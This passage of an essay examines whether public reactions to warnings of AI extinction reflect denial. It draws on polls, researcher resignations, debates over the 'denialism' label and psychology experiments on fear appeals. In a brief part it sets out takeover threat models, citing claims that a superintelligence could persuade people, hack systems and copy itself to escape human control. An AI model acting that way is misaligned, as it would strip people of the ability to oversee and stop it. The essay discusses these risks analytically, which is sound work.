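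Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The size of the change depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
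|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about it before.)

Bayes' theorem would predict roughly this result, because the arguments were new evidence to the newcomers, while people who knew the subject had already taken them into account. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with the others. If a frightening argument usually made people defensive, some of the newcomers should have lowered their estimates, but none did. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers.

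However, the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and people who avoid the subject would have stayed at home. Even before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt the occasion called for it, and Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed the results. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The drop among experts came from two people.

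The audience was also far more worried than specialists. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a probability of 5 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because that survey did not ask researchers to assume unimpeded development and AI has advanced a great deal since then. But a person who adopts the median researcher's figure is deferring to expertise.

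### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI under human control, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems far more intelligent than people. Futrelle reported that two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, then left for the research group METR with similar warnings.

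SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes what followed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI's capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea, as did Elon Musk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), having announced their plans before Coxon resigned. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called the fears a hoax. Some academics were also unconvinced, including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called such scenarios a distraction from real issues.

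These warnings should have persuaded a Bayesian listener more than most warnings would. Coxon gave up his job to make his, so it was unlikely to be marketing, and the company heads agreed with much of what the researchers said. The events also did some of what Yudkowsky said no event would do, because people are unlikely to look foolish for repeating the worries of those who build the technology. But because of the President's response, the public still had no agreed signal.

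Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September. Sixty-three per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and 48 per cent wanted to pause development, while 31 per cent wanted to continue it. Only about half thought that AI leaders who warn of such risks believe what they say. The other half would have had little reason to treat those warnings as evidence of danger.

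SmarterArticles concludes that belief rose from 53 per cent the previous October to 63 per cent, but the two figures come from different questions. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could reasonably call it moderate but would not say that extinction was likely. The 63 per cent comprises the 26 per cent who chose "moderate", the 20 per cent who chose "significant" and the 17 per cent who chose "almost certain". Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), also presents an estimate of risk as fear.

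Later polls found broad support for caution. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People worried even more about humans using AI to harm each other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

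SmarterArticles nevertheless says of the public's behaviour that "Nothing happened". People read the warnings, went to work and carried on using chatbots. Its main evidence is a protest in London in which about 300 people marched past the offices of AI companies. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. But the march took place in February, more than six months before the warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. SmarterArticles also mentions that AI was missing from a Gallup survey of Americans' worries in March. AI was not among the 16 categories Gallup measured, so its absence does not show how worried people were. What people say still differs from what they do, and a month may be too short for Grace's gradual process to show results.

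### Believing in the danger and carrying on

One possible explanation is that people hold the belief less firmly than it appears, since answering a pollster has no consequences for them. The Yahoo/YouGov results give some support for this. Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24 per cent must therefore have called both likely, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile, even if they do not strictly contradict each other. Fifty-three per cent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47 per cent expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least 6 per cent therefore apparently thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

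The survey's design may have contributed. People could answer "not sure" to many of the other questions, but the extinction result included only people who had called extinction likely or unlikely. The question also gave no date, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years could sincerely call it likely and still save for retirement.

A pollster could test how firm the answers are by returning to the same people a month later, asking for a percentage and a date, and letting them say that they don't know. A choice with money at stake would tell us more. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a researcher could offer people $100 now if they agree to pay back $300 in ten years. Anyone who thinks humanity will probably be gone by then should find the offer attractive. Some people would accept just because they need the money, so the test would have to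 compare believers with doubters who are equally short of cash.

Other people may believe in the danger but have low efficacy, meaning they don't think they can reduce it. A nurse in Ohio cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, and she may doubt that her senator would read a letter about one. Suppose her letter had one chance in a hundred million of preventing human extinction. That would make no noticeable difference to her own prospects, but it would save 80 lives on average, counting all eight billion people alive today, so someone who cared equally about everyone might well write it. Most people don't make such calculations about voting or charity either, and their not doing so can be explained without dread.

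People do act against AI when they have an obvious way to do so. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, companies cancelled a record number of data centres, which house the computers behind AI, in the first quarter of 2026 as local communities resisted them. Residents can go to a planning meeting and see whether they have won. But the people in Axios' account were worried about jobs, electricity prices and the environment, not extinction. The comparison with extinction risk is suggestive at best, because both the worry and the chance of success were different.

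An experiment could test whether powerlessness keeps people from acting. Researchers could recruit people who firmly believe that AI may cause extinction and give half of them a specific action to take, such as calling a legislator who is undecided about a safety bill, along with good evidence that such calls have changed votes. If many more people in that half act than in the other, a sense of powerlessness was holding people back.

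People who do nothing even when acting is easy and likely to help would be better candidates for what Cohen called implicatory denial, in which people accept a fact but not what it requires of them. Many people already accept one implication, since they want slower development and independent safety standards. Denial would have to explain why they don't act on this view themselves. It would also have to be more common among those who find the prospect most painful.

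Yudkowsky suggests another way to tell powerlessness from denial: anyone who sincerely believes that a catastrophe is coming and that nothing can be done should be alarmed by the second belief and keep checking whether it is true. He recommends that researchers in this position spend two hours trying to think of something useful to do, and warns that they may sabotage the search because having nothing to do is more comfortable. A survey could offer people who expect a catastrophe a free one-page list of effective actions. Those who feel powerless should want to read it and be relieved to find something they could do. Those in denial would be more likely to leave it unopened, particularly if they had been told that the actions worked.

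## The case that "denial" is a label for dismissing critics

In her caffeine experiments, Kunda treated denial as a hypothesis about particular people that evidence could support or refute. In public argument, writers usually apply the word to a whole camp of opponents whom nobody has tested. Some of those opponents think writers use it to avoid answering them.

### Refusing the premises

In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) objects to how Rosenberg and Ethan Mollick describe critics like her. Rosenberg had written that society was in denial. Mollick, a business school professor who is enthusiastic about AI, had said on a podcast that critics who call AI a scam that will go away are leaving the conversation about how to limit its harm. Bender thinks these descriptions portray opponents as frightened, badly informed or wishful, and ignore the work they do. She and the sociologist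 Alex Hanna had written a book, *The AI Con*, about the harm caused by making and using the systems companies sell as AI.

In her view, Rosenberg and Mollick count people as taking part only if they accept that AI is a thing, that it is inevitable, that it has promise and that it will bring unlimited productivity. She rejects all four claims. In rejecting the first, she objects to the category and does not deny that chatbots exist. Companies sell chatbots, image generators and many other kinds of automation under one name, so anyone who asks whether "AI" works is already treating them as one technology with one future. A school considering a program to mark essays can find out whether it marks them fairly without having an opinion about machine minds.

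Bender lists people who oppose AI in practice, including activists who fight the largest data centres, labour organisers, artists who say companies stole their work, and teachers who help students see through the marketing. These people engage with the subject, unlike the investor who avoids looking at an account balance. A union official who negotiates over AI probably reads more about it than most people do, and she acts on what she believes.

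She could still be reasoning with a motive. Someone who has spent two years fighting a data centre has a reason to hope the programs inside it are useless, and may judge evidence of their usefulness harshly. Bender says flatly that opponents are not afraid, under-informed or wishful, but she offers no more evidence about their motives than Rosenberg does. Her list shows only that many of them are not hiding from AI.

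Bender also disagrees with Mollick about testing. He wants critics to try as hard as they can to make AI do difficult things before they conclude that it can't. She refuses because she does not think it is her job to test companies' products for them. That is reasonable for someone who objects to how the companies treat workers, but less so for anyone who says the products do not work, because that claim needs the sort of test Mollick describes.

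### Denialism and denial

In Mind Matters, Stevens points out that Rosenberg's argument shifts from denialism to denial. A writer who accuses people of denialism has to say who is rejecting which established fact, and what the proof is. Rosenberg names no denialist, as Bender also complains. He instead discusses grief and the loss of cognitive supremacy, which concern denial in the sense of recoiling from bad news. People do sometimes react that way, and a reader who agrees may think Rosenberg has also shown that AI's critics reject established facts.

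Accusing someone of denialism takes different evidence from accusing them of being in denial, and either accusation could be proved without the other. Suppose a columnist wrote in October 2025 that AI progress was ending. To show that her claim was denialism, Rosenberg would have to prove that progress was continuing and that she had persistently rejected the proof. To show that she was in denial, he would need evidence about what she feared.

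Stevens calls Rosenberg's tactic "poisoning the well", which means discrediting people in advance so that an audience will dismiss what they say. For example, a reader who has just been told that AI's critics are grieving may treat a complaint about a chatbot's mistakes as a symptom of grief, without checking whether the chatbot makes those mistakes. Stevens also worries that name-calling will stop the two camps from working together on problems such as the criminal use of AI.

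### Why a motive does not refute a belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for the structure of a molecule, but later experiments confirmed that benzene is a ring.

C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for a version of this mistake that concerns motives. In an essay from the 1940s, he imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father is arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy decides that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

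Lewis thought we have to show that people are wrong before we explain why they are wrong. His example was a man who works out his accounts and says he has a large balance at the bank. If we suspect wishful thinking, we have to check his sums. His wishes might explain a mistake, but if the sums are right, his wishes don't matter. Similarly, a sceptic might say that language models cannot reason because they only predict words. Whether he is right doesn't depend on his fears, so replying "you're worried about your job" doesn't answer his claim.

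This rule protects Stevens too. He is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and Mind Matters asks its readers for donations to support work on AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Turing would have expected people with that belief to resist the idea of a thinking machine. But whatever Stevens's motives, anyone can check whether Rosenberg's essay names a denialist.

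### When motives matter

We have to consider people's motives when we rely on their word. Suppose a man accused of robbery has a brother who testifies that they were out fishing that night. The jurors cannot check this, and the brother would probably say it even if it were false, so they should give it little weight. If he then produces harbour camera footage of the accused on the boat, his loyalty matters much less, because the jurors can rely on the camera. They might still ask what the camera recorded an hour later, since people with an interest in the outcome can mislead by choosing what to show, even if everything they show is genuine.

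Most people who hear about AI risk are like those jurors, since they cannot inspect a company's unreleased models and have no time to read the research. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed, and compares the industry to tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. This is a good reason to discount an AI company's bare assurance that its product is harmless, but a much weaker reason to discount a detailed argument by one of its engineers if outsiders can check it. Testimony that goes against the speaker's interests, as Coxon's did, deserves more weight.

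Even when a motive does matter, finding one only removes support for a claim. A clock that stopped at three gives us no evidence about whether it is three o'clock now. Similarly, if every sceptic doubted machine minds purely from fear, their doubts would not be evidence either way, and we would have to study the machines themselves.

### The same charge against people who fear AI

Critics of the extinction forecast also explain their opponents by their motives. Swoboda and colleagues collect several examples. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk helps the companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that politicians can use it to distract from their failure to deal with the harm AI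 is already doing.

Gebru and Yampolskiy therefore attribute opposite beliefs to the same interest. She thinks the industry gains by exaggerating the danger, and he thinks it gains by denying it. Both may be right, perhaps about different companies, or about one company that tells investors its product is immensely powerful and tells regulators it is safe. But we cannot predict whether a company will exaggerate the danger or deny it just from knowing that it wants to make money.

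Yampolskiy also lists names that sceptics have called AI safety researchers, such as "paranoid", "technophobic" and "crypto-religious". Yet he helped popularise a label for the sceptics, "AI risk denial". He adapts its definition from one for climate change denial, so that it covers unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He cites open letters with thousands of signatures and the growth of AI safety research centres as evidence of a consensus. People who join such centres presumably tend to think already that AI is dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who did not need to believe in warming before entering the field.

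He then discounts most of the people who might disagree. He says that psychologists and web developers are not experts, and that most AI researchers are experts in the wrong thing, much as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. His point about expertise is fair, but combined with his definition it leaves hardly anybody qualified to dissent. He does call the sceptics smart and ethical, and he accepts that "scepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

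Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, blames vested interests, mostly financial, for motivated reasoning and groupthink throughout the AI debate. He seems right to include both camps, since both have money and reputations at stake. But he does not measure how much of the disagreement these biases explain.

### Mapping the arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the points on which optimists and pessimists about AI first disagree. They analysed the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours and whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. The first version of the study appeared in December 2025. A revision in September 2026 covered episodes 1 to 493 and 1,943 conclusions that guests had reached about AI.

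Language models did most of the analysis. In the first version, two models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. They also filled in premises the guest had left unsaid. A third model compared the results and chose between them or combined them. The models sorted premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for the earliest premise on which the two guests disagreed.

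For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun told Fridman that stories of sudden extinction are implausible, while Yampolskiy told Fridman that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. In the models, this disagreement comes from their premises about controlling AI, not about each other's state of mind. LeCun's premise is that people can control AI's behaviour through its design, and Yampolskiy's is that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

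The revised study compared 7,477 pairs of opposing conclusions about existential risk. The guests' first disagreement was about cause and effect in 40 per cent of pairs, forecasts in 26 per cent, current facts in 19 per cent, values or priorities in 11 per cent and definitions in 4 per cent. The first version put values at only 1 per cent, so the proportions depend partly on which episodes are chosen and how the models sort premises. In both versions, most disagreements began with how AI works or what will happen.

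Truong and colleagues' revision lists every line of argument about existential risk, with the number of chains of reasoning that used it. Among the pessimists, six chains from six speakers blamed complacency and denial, including "motivated cognition" among researchers who find the risks unsettling. Among the optimists, two chains traced the fear of AI to culture and a century of stories about robot takeovers, one traced it to status anxiety, and one compared it to a new religion. On this reading, 10 of the 216 chains, about 5 per cent, explained the other side's beliefs by something other than the evidence. Truong and colleagues did not set out to count accusations of bad motives, and they make no claim about why people argue as they do.

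Six and four are both small numbers, so the difference between them means little. Some of the six pessimists may have meant only that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, which is an ordinary mistake. The true number of accusations could be higher, because the models were used to find reasoning about AI and may have left out passing remarks about opponents. Guests in a long, friendly interview may also be more polite than essayists. Still, when people had hours to explain their views on extinction, most of their arguments were about AI.

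The speaker who mentioned status anxiety said that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around, feel threatened by a machine that might be cleverer, and so exaggerate its danger. Turing had used much the same feeling to explain why intellectuals would refuse to believe that machines could think. Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who also thinks that a threat to people's self-worth could make them reject information about superintelligence. If wounded pride can lead one professor to say that machines will never match him and another to say that they will kill everyone, knowing that a professor is proud does not tell us which claim to distrust. To support the speaker's explanation, somebody would have to show that people with more status to lose are more afraid of AI than equally well-informed people with less.

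The explanation from fiction has a similar weakness, because a fear learned from stories can still be justified. Fairy tales are poor evidence about wolves, but many children first learn from them that wolves are dangerous, which is true.

### Judging the objections on their merits

One can assess critics' arguments without asking why they make them. Swoboda and colleagues took three objections to the extinction forecast that had appeared mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, wrote each out as premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the premises were true. They rejected all three as reasons to give extinction less attention, without calling anybody a denier.

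The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. It supposedly does this by attracting investment, letting executives dominate policy discussions, and getting companies and politicians to focus on the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harm. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, for example, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about extinction. They also noted that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what the objection implies.

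They conceded that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from a program's training data might do nothing to make a superintelligence safe. The evidence on how politicians behave also consists of only a few examples, mostly from 2023 and 2024. But even if the objection were entirely right, it would show only that people should talk less about extinction, not that the warnings are false.

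According to the second objection, AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, which we already have good reasons to reduce, so we need not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues replied that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also thought that a defender of the objection might end up describing every possible accident as a human failing. The claim would then be true by definition and give no guidance.

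The third objection is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and so would have a reason to keep them alive. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could persuade people, break into their systems and copy itself, so people must stop before anyone builds it. They doubt that people would do so, because developers might not recognise the danger in time and competitors might not cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

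Their answer about what a superintelligence could do relies heavily on defining it as something far better than humans at almost everything. A machine could be better than any human at planning and still need people to run the power stations, unless robots could do that work, which depends on the state of robotics. The answer about cooperation has better evidence, although the heads of several leading companies said in September 2026 that they supported slower progress.

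One of the writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. Bulver would have dismissed the argument for that reason alone. But its steps are explicit, so a reader can find the gap in the answer about power stations without knowing where the writers work.

A person can raise any of the three objections without avoiding the subject of machine minds. Someone who says there will be chances to stop has granted, at least for the sake of argument, that a dangerous superintelligence is possible. Someone who blames human failings usually accepts that AI can do serious harm. Calling these people deniers would misdescribe what they think, even if they are wrong.

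### Claims that events have overtaken

The late-2025 claim that AI progress had stalled was false, as Rosenberg said. METR, whose measurements Bregman cited, had estimated that GPT-5 could complete coding tasks that would take a skilled person a little over two hours. By early 2026, AI could complete tasks that would take 12 hours.

That does not make his diagnosis right. Someone with no feelings about machines could have tried GPT-5, been disappointed and wrongly concluded that progress was slowing. People make bad forecasts for many reasons, so an error doesn't prove that the forecaster was afraid, and someone who is afraid may still be right. Someone who repeats the claim at the end of 2026 is in a worse position, because he has to explain away a year of results. Stevens himself gives "AI systems never improve" as an example of real denialism.

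Many other objections never depended on progress stalling. Suppose a translators' union complains to a publisher that machine translations of medical leaflets contain dangerous mistakes, that the publisher trained its program on members' work without paying them, and that it introduced the program without consulting anyone. If next year's program makes fewer mistakes than the translators do, the union should drop the first complaint. The other two would be just as strong, and they are the kind that Bender mostly makes when she writes about stolen art and technology imposed on workers without their say. They may even become more urgent, because a publisher with an excellent program needs its translators less and has less reason to listen to them.

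## Experiments on whether threatening news lowers belief

Psychologists and economists have tested for motivated denial, mostly about climate change, health and money rather than AI. Some studies measured whether people believed a frightening claim, others whether they wanted to hear about it, and others whether they acted on it. Much of the apparent disagreement between the results comes from these different measures.

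### Disliking the remedy

People may deny that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies. In one experiment, Americans read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with either a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market one, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today (2014), the news service of Campbell and Kay's university, 55 per cent of Republicans accepted the forecast when it came with the free-market remedy, but 22 per cent did when it came with regulation. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

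Supporters of gun control showed the same bias as conservatives. In an experiment about violent break-ins, they thought break-ins were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

These experiments come close to the test by changed consequences, since a carbon tax does not affect how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. But the samples were small, ranging from 120 to 188 people. Even the largest has fewer than 50 people per group on average when divided by party and remedy, so a gap of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

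Readers may also have guessed the writer's politics from the remedy. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax could suspect that a political opponent wrote both, and trust the forecast less for that reason. To rule this out, an experimenter could tell readers that a named scientist made the forecast and that a coin toss decided which remedy to print beside it.

If solution aversion does affect opinions about AI, it could affect people who aren't afraid of machines. An investor who dislikes government control might accept that AI could be catastrophic when the proposed remedy is more research, but doubt it when the proposed remedy is a worldwide ban.

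### Dire warnings and belief in a just world

Some people believe strongly that the world is just, meaning that people mostly get what they deserve. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, thought that dire climate warnings would threaten this belief, because the victims of climate change would include innocent children. People who hold the belief could protect it by doubting the warnings.

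The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read articles that began with the same facts about warming, then either described devastation or said that human ingenuity could find solutions. Students who read the bleak version became more sceptical that warming was happening, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read the hopeful version became more willing to accept that it was.

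The other experiment tried to change belief in a just world directly. Forty-five volunteers unscrambled sentences saying either that justice prevails or that it often does not, then watched a video that used children in danger to illustrate the threat of global warming. Those whose sentences said that justice prevails were more sceptical of global warming afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. The sentences were assigned at random, so this design controls for differences in people's earlier opinions better than the experiment with students did.

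Both experiments were small, and small studies can usually detect an effect only if it happens to look large. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many. Both original researchers joined the project. The student experiment also compared a frightening article with one that offered a solution, so the students may have been reacting to the missing solution more than to the devastation.

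System justification theory similarly predicts that people will resist news that their society's way of life is destroying the environment, because they are motivated to see that society as fair and legitimate. In 2010 Feygina and colleagues reported a two-sentence remedy. All 41 student participants read about how much their well-being depended on their country, and half also read that protecting the environment was patriotic and would preserve the American way of life. Among students who did not read these two sentences, those who defended the system more strongly intended to do less for the environment. This link disappeared among students who read them.

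In *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. This time the patriotic sentences did not change the link between defending the system and people's intentions, but the petition result partly recurred. The estimated share of strong defenders of the system who were willing to sign most of the petitions rose from 34 to 49 per cent, while the share of weak defenders fell from 61 to 47 per cent. When Kim and colleagues counted the petitions each person would sign, instead of sorting people into three categories, they found a difference only among people who scored extremely high on defending the system.

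They also added a group that read nothing before answering. In this group, strong defenders of the system did intend to do less, as the theory predicts. The passage about depending on one's country, which Feygina and colleagues had shown to all their participants, may therefore have changed the answers by itself.

Neither experiment measured whether people believed that the environment was in danger. Kim and colleagues describe a study in 63 countries that did measure belief in climate change, and a similar message raised it by 0.85 per cent. If a wish to protect the system causes much of the disbelief, this kind of message does very little to relieve that wish.

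### Looking away

Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), studied avoidance of information rather than disbelief. They thought that people who find an issue too complex feel dependent on the government to deal with it, which leads them to trust the government more and then to avoid information that might disturb this trust. They ran five studies with 511 adults in the United States and Canada.

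In one study, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complex description of the economy. Those who read the complex one felt more helpless, trusted the government more and were less interested in learning about the economy. In another study, of 163 Americans, people who felt they knew little about oil supplies were even more reluctant to learn about them when a shortage seemed imminent. This pattern worries people who warn about AI, because it means urgency can make an uninformed person less curious.

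Someone who hears that a subject is bewildering may just conclude that learning about it would take too long. But that doesn't explain another result, in which people badly affected by the recession avoided information that cast doubt on the government's handling of the economy but not favourable information, which takes as long to read. However, these studies mostly relied on what people said they wanted to read.

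Investors' logins show what people do when their own money is at stake. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that investors checked their Swedish and American accounts more often when the market was rising than when it was flat or falling. In a later study of American retirement accounts, Sicherman and colleagues (2016) found that logins fell by 9.5 per cent after the market declined. This avoidance, known as the ostrich effect, is therefore real in these accounts but modest, since most of the usual logins continued.

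Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found the opposite among 617 customers of a British online broker, who logged in more often after both gains and daily losses. They called this the meerkat effect, after an animal known for keeping watch. One possible explanation is that people are less likely to look away from bad news when they can act on it. People who trade shares online can respond to a loss, while someone with a retirement fund usually can't do anything useful about a bad day.

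### How fear can lead to action or defence

The extended parallel process model, a theory of frightening messages developed by the communication researcher Kim Witte, makes this idea precise. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied it to environmental and technological dangers. Suppose a woman hears that radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, may be seeping into her house. According to the model, she responds as follows:

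1. She judges the threat, which depends on how likely the gas is to affect her and how serious the harm would be. If the threat seems small or irrelevant, she stops there and does nothing.
2. If the threat seems large, she judges her efficacy. She asks whether the recommended remedy works and whether she is able to carry it out.
3. If her efficacy seems greater than the threat, she tries to control the danger, for example by testing the house.
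4. If the threat seems greater than her efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, play down the danger or decide that someone is manipulating her.

The threat determines how strongly the woman responds, and efficacy determines whether she acts or reacts defensively. The threat begins to outweigh efficacy at what Witte calls the critical point. If she has moderate confidence in the remedy, a more frightening message should make her more likely to test the house up to that point, and less likely beyond it.

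American homeowners mostly ignored official warnings about radon in 1988, although the test was cheap and simple. Witte thinks they didn't get past the first step, judging the threat, because many assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. She expects a different response to dangers that are both dreaded and unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents. People see these as great threats that they can do little about, so someone who lives beside a reactor may deny that it could fail or refuse to think about it.

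Governments can make this worse by offering only reassurance. After Chernobyl, European authorities told people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. Another 43 per cent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

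Catastrophic machine minds would be among the dreaded and unfamiliar dangers. If the model is right, powerlessness turns fear into denial, so powerlessness and denial can both explain the public's response. Giving people something effective to do should then make them more willing to believe in the danger, as well as more likely to act.

The model is hard to refute, because threat and efficacy have no common unit and Witte does not say in advance where the critical point lies. If a frightening message fails, a defender of the model can always say that the audience had passed that point. Witte also counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, but a protest can close a reactor, and the neighbours may have chosen it for that reason. Bender would presumably say the same of people who campaign against data centres.

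### What happens when researchers frighten people

Tannenbaum, Albarracín and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles in a meta-analysis covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The average effect was *d* = 0.29, close to the 0.27 in Tannenbaum's dissertation, *Appealing to fear* (2015). The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With a *d* of 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would have about a 58 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not.

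Messages worked better when they explained how to avoid the threat, as Witte would expect, but messages without this advice still had a small positive effect. Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a less favourable conclusion under stricter rules. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour, and only six qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but they test Witte's central claim more directly than the larger summary does.

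*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, in this case whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours such messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

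The outcome most relevant to the argument from fear is belief in the threat. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that strongly frightening messages made people think a danger was more serious and more likely to affect them, but provoked the most defensiveness when people had little confidence that they could avert it. A message can therefore raise belief on average while making some readers defensive.

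These results make it unlikely that frightening people usually leads to disbelief. But most of the experiments concerned health threats, which people can guard against with measures such as condoms or vaccines. They are weaker evidence about a threat to all of humanity, against which individuals have no reliable protection. The climate experiments are closer to that case, but the ones that found a backlash are much smaller.

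### The same evidence with different starting points

Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, did find a backlash in two experiments with 1,576 people in total. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting the data. Participants read summaries of research on violent video games, which either all reported that the games increase aggression or all reported no effect. Seetahul and Greitemeyer measured participants' beliefs indirectly before and after the reading, to make them less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

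People who rarely or never played violent games moved towards whichever conclusion they had read. Frequent players kept believing that the games do not increase aggression. After reading that the games do harm, the heaviest players moved towards believing that the games *reduce* aggression.

The researchers think the heaviest players were defending themselves against a threatening claim. But the experiment did not assign people to play. A man who has played shooting games every evening for fifteen years with friends who are all gentle people has a reason to dislike the research, and he also has evidence against it. The identification problem is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of his dislike from the effect of his evidence.

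A calculation shows how differently people could judge a study just because of their starting beliefs. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are so badly flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. Readers can't tell which kind they have. If a reader's prior probability that games cause aggression is *c*, then after a study reports that they do, the reader should think:

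- the chance that games cause aggression is 0.75*c* / (0.5*c* + 0.25)
- the chance that the study is sound is 0.5*c* / (0.5*c* + 0.25)

A teacher who starts at 50 per cent should end at 75 per cent, and should still give the study an even chance of being sound. The player, who starts at 5 per cent, should end at about 14 per cent and give the study only a 9 per cent chance of being sound. He has followed the rules of probability exactly, but an observer who saw him dismiss a study that the teacher found fairly convincing might accuse him of motivated reasoning.

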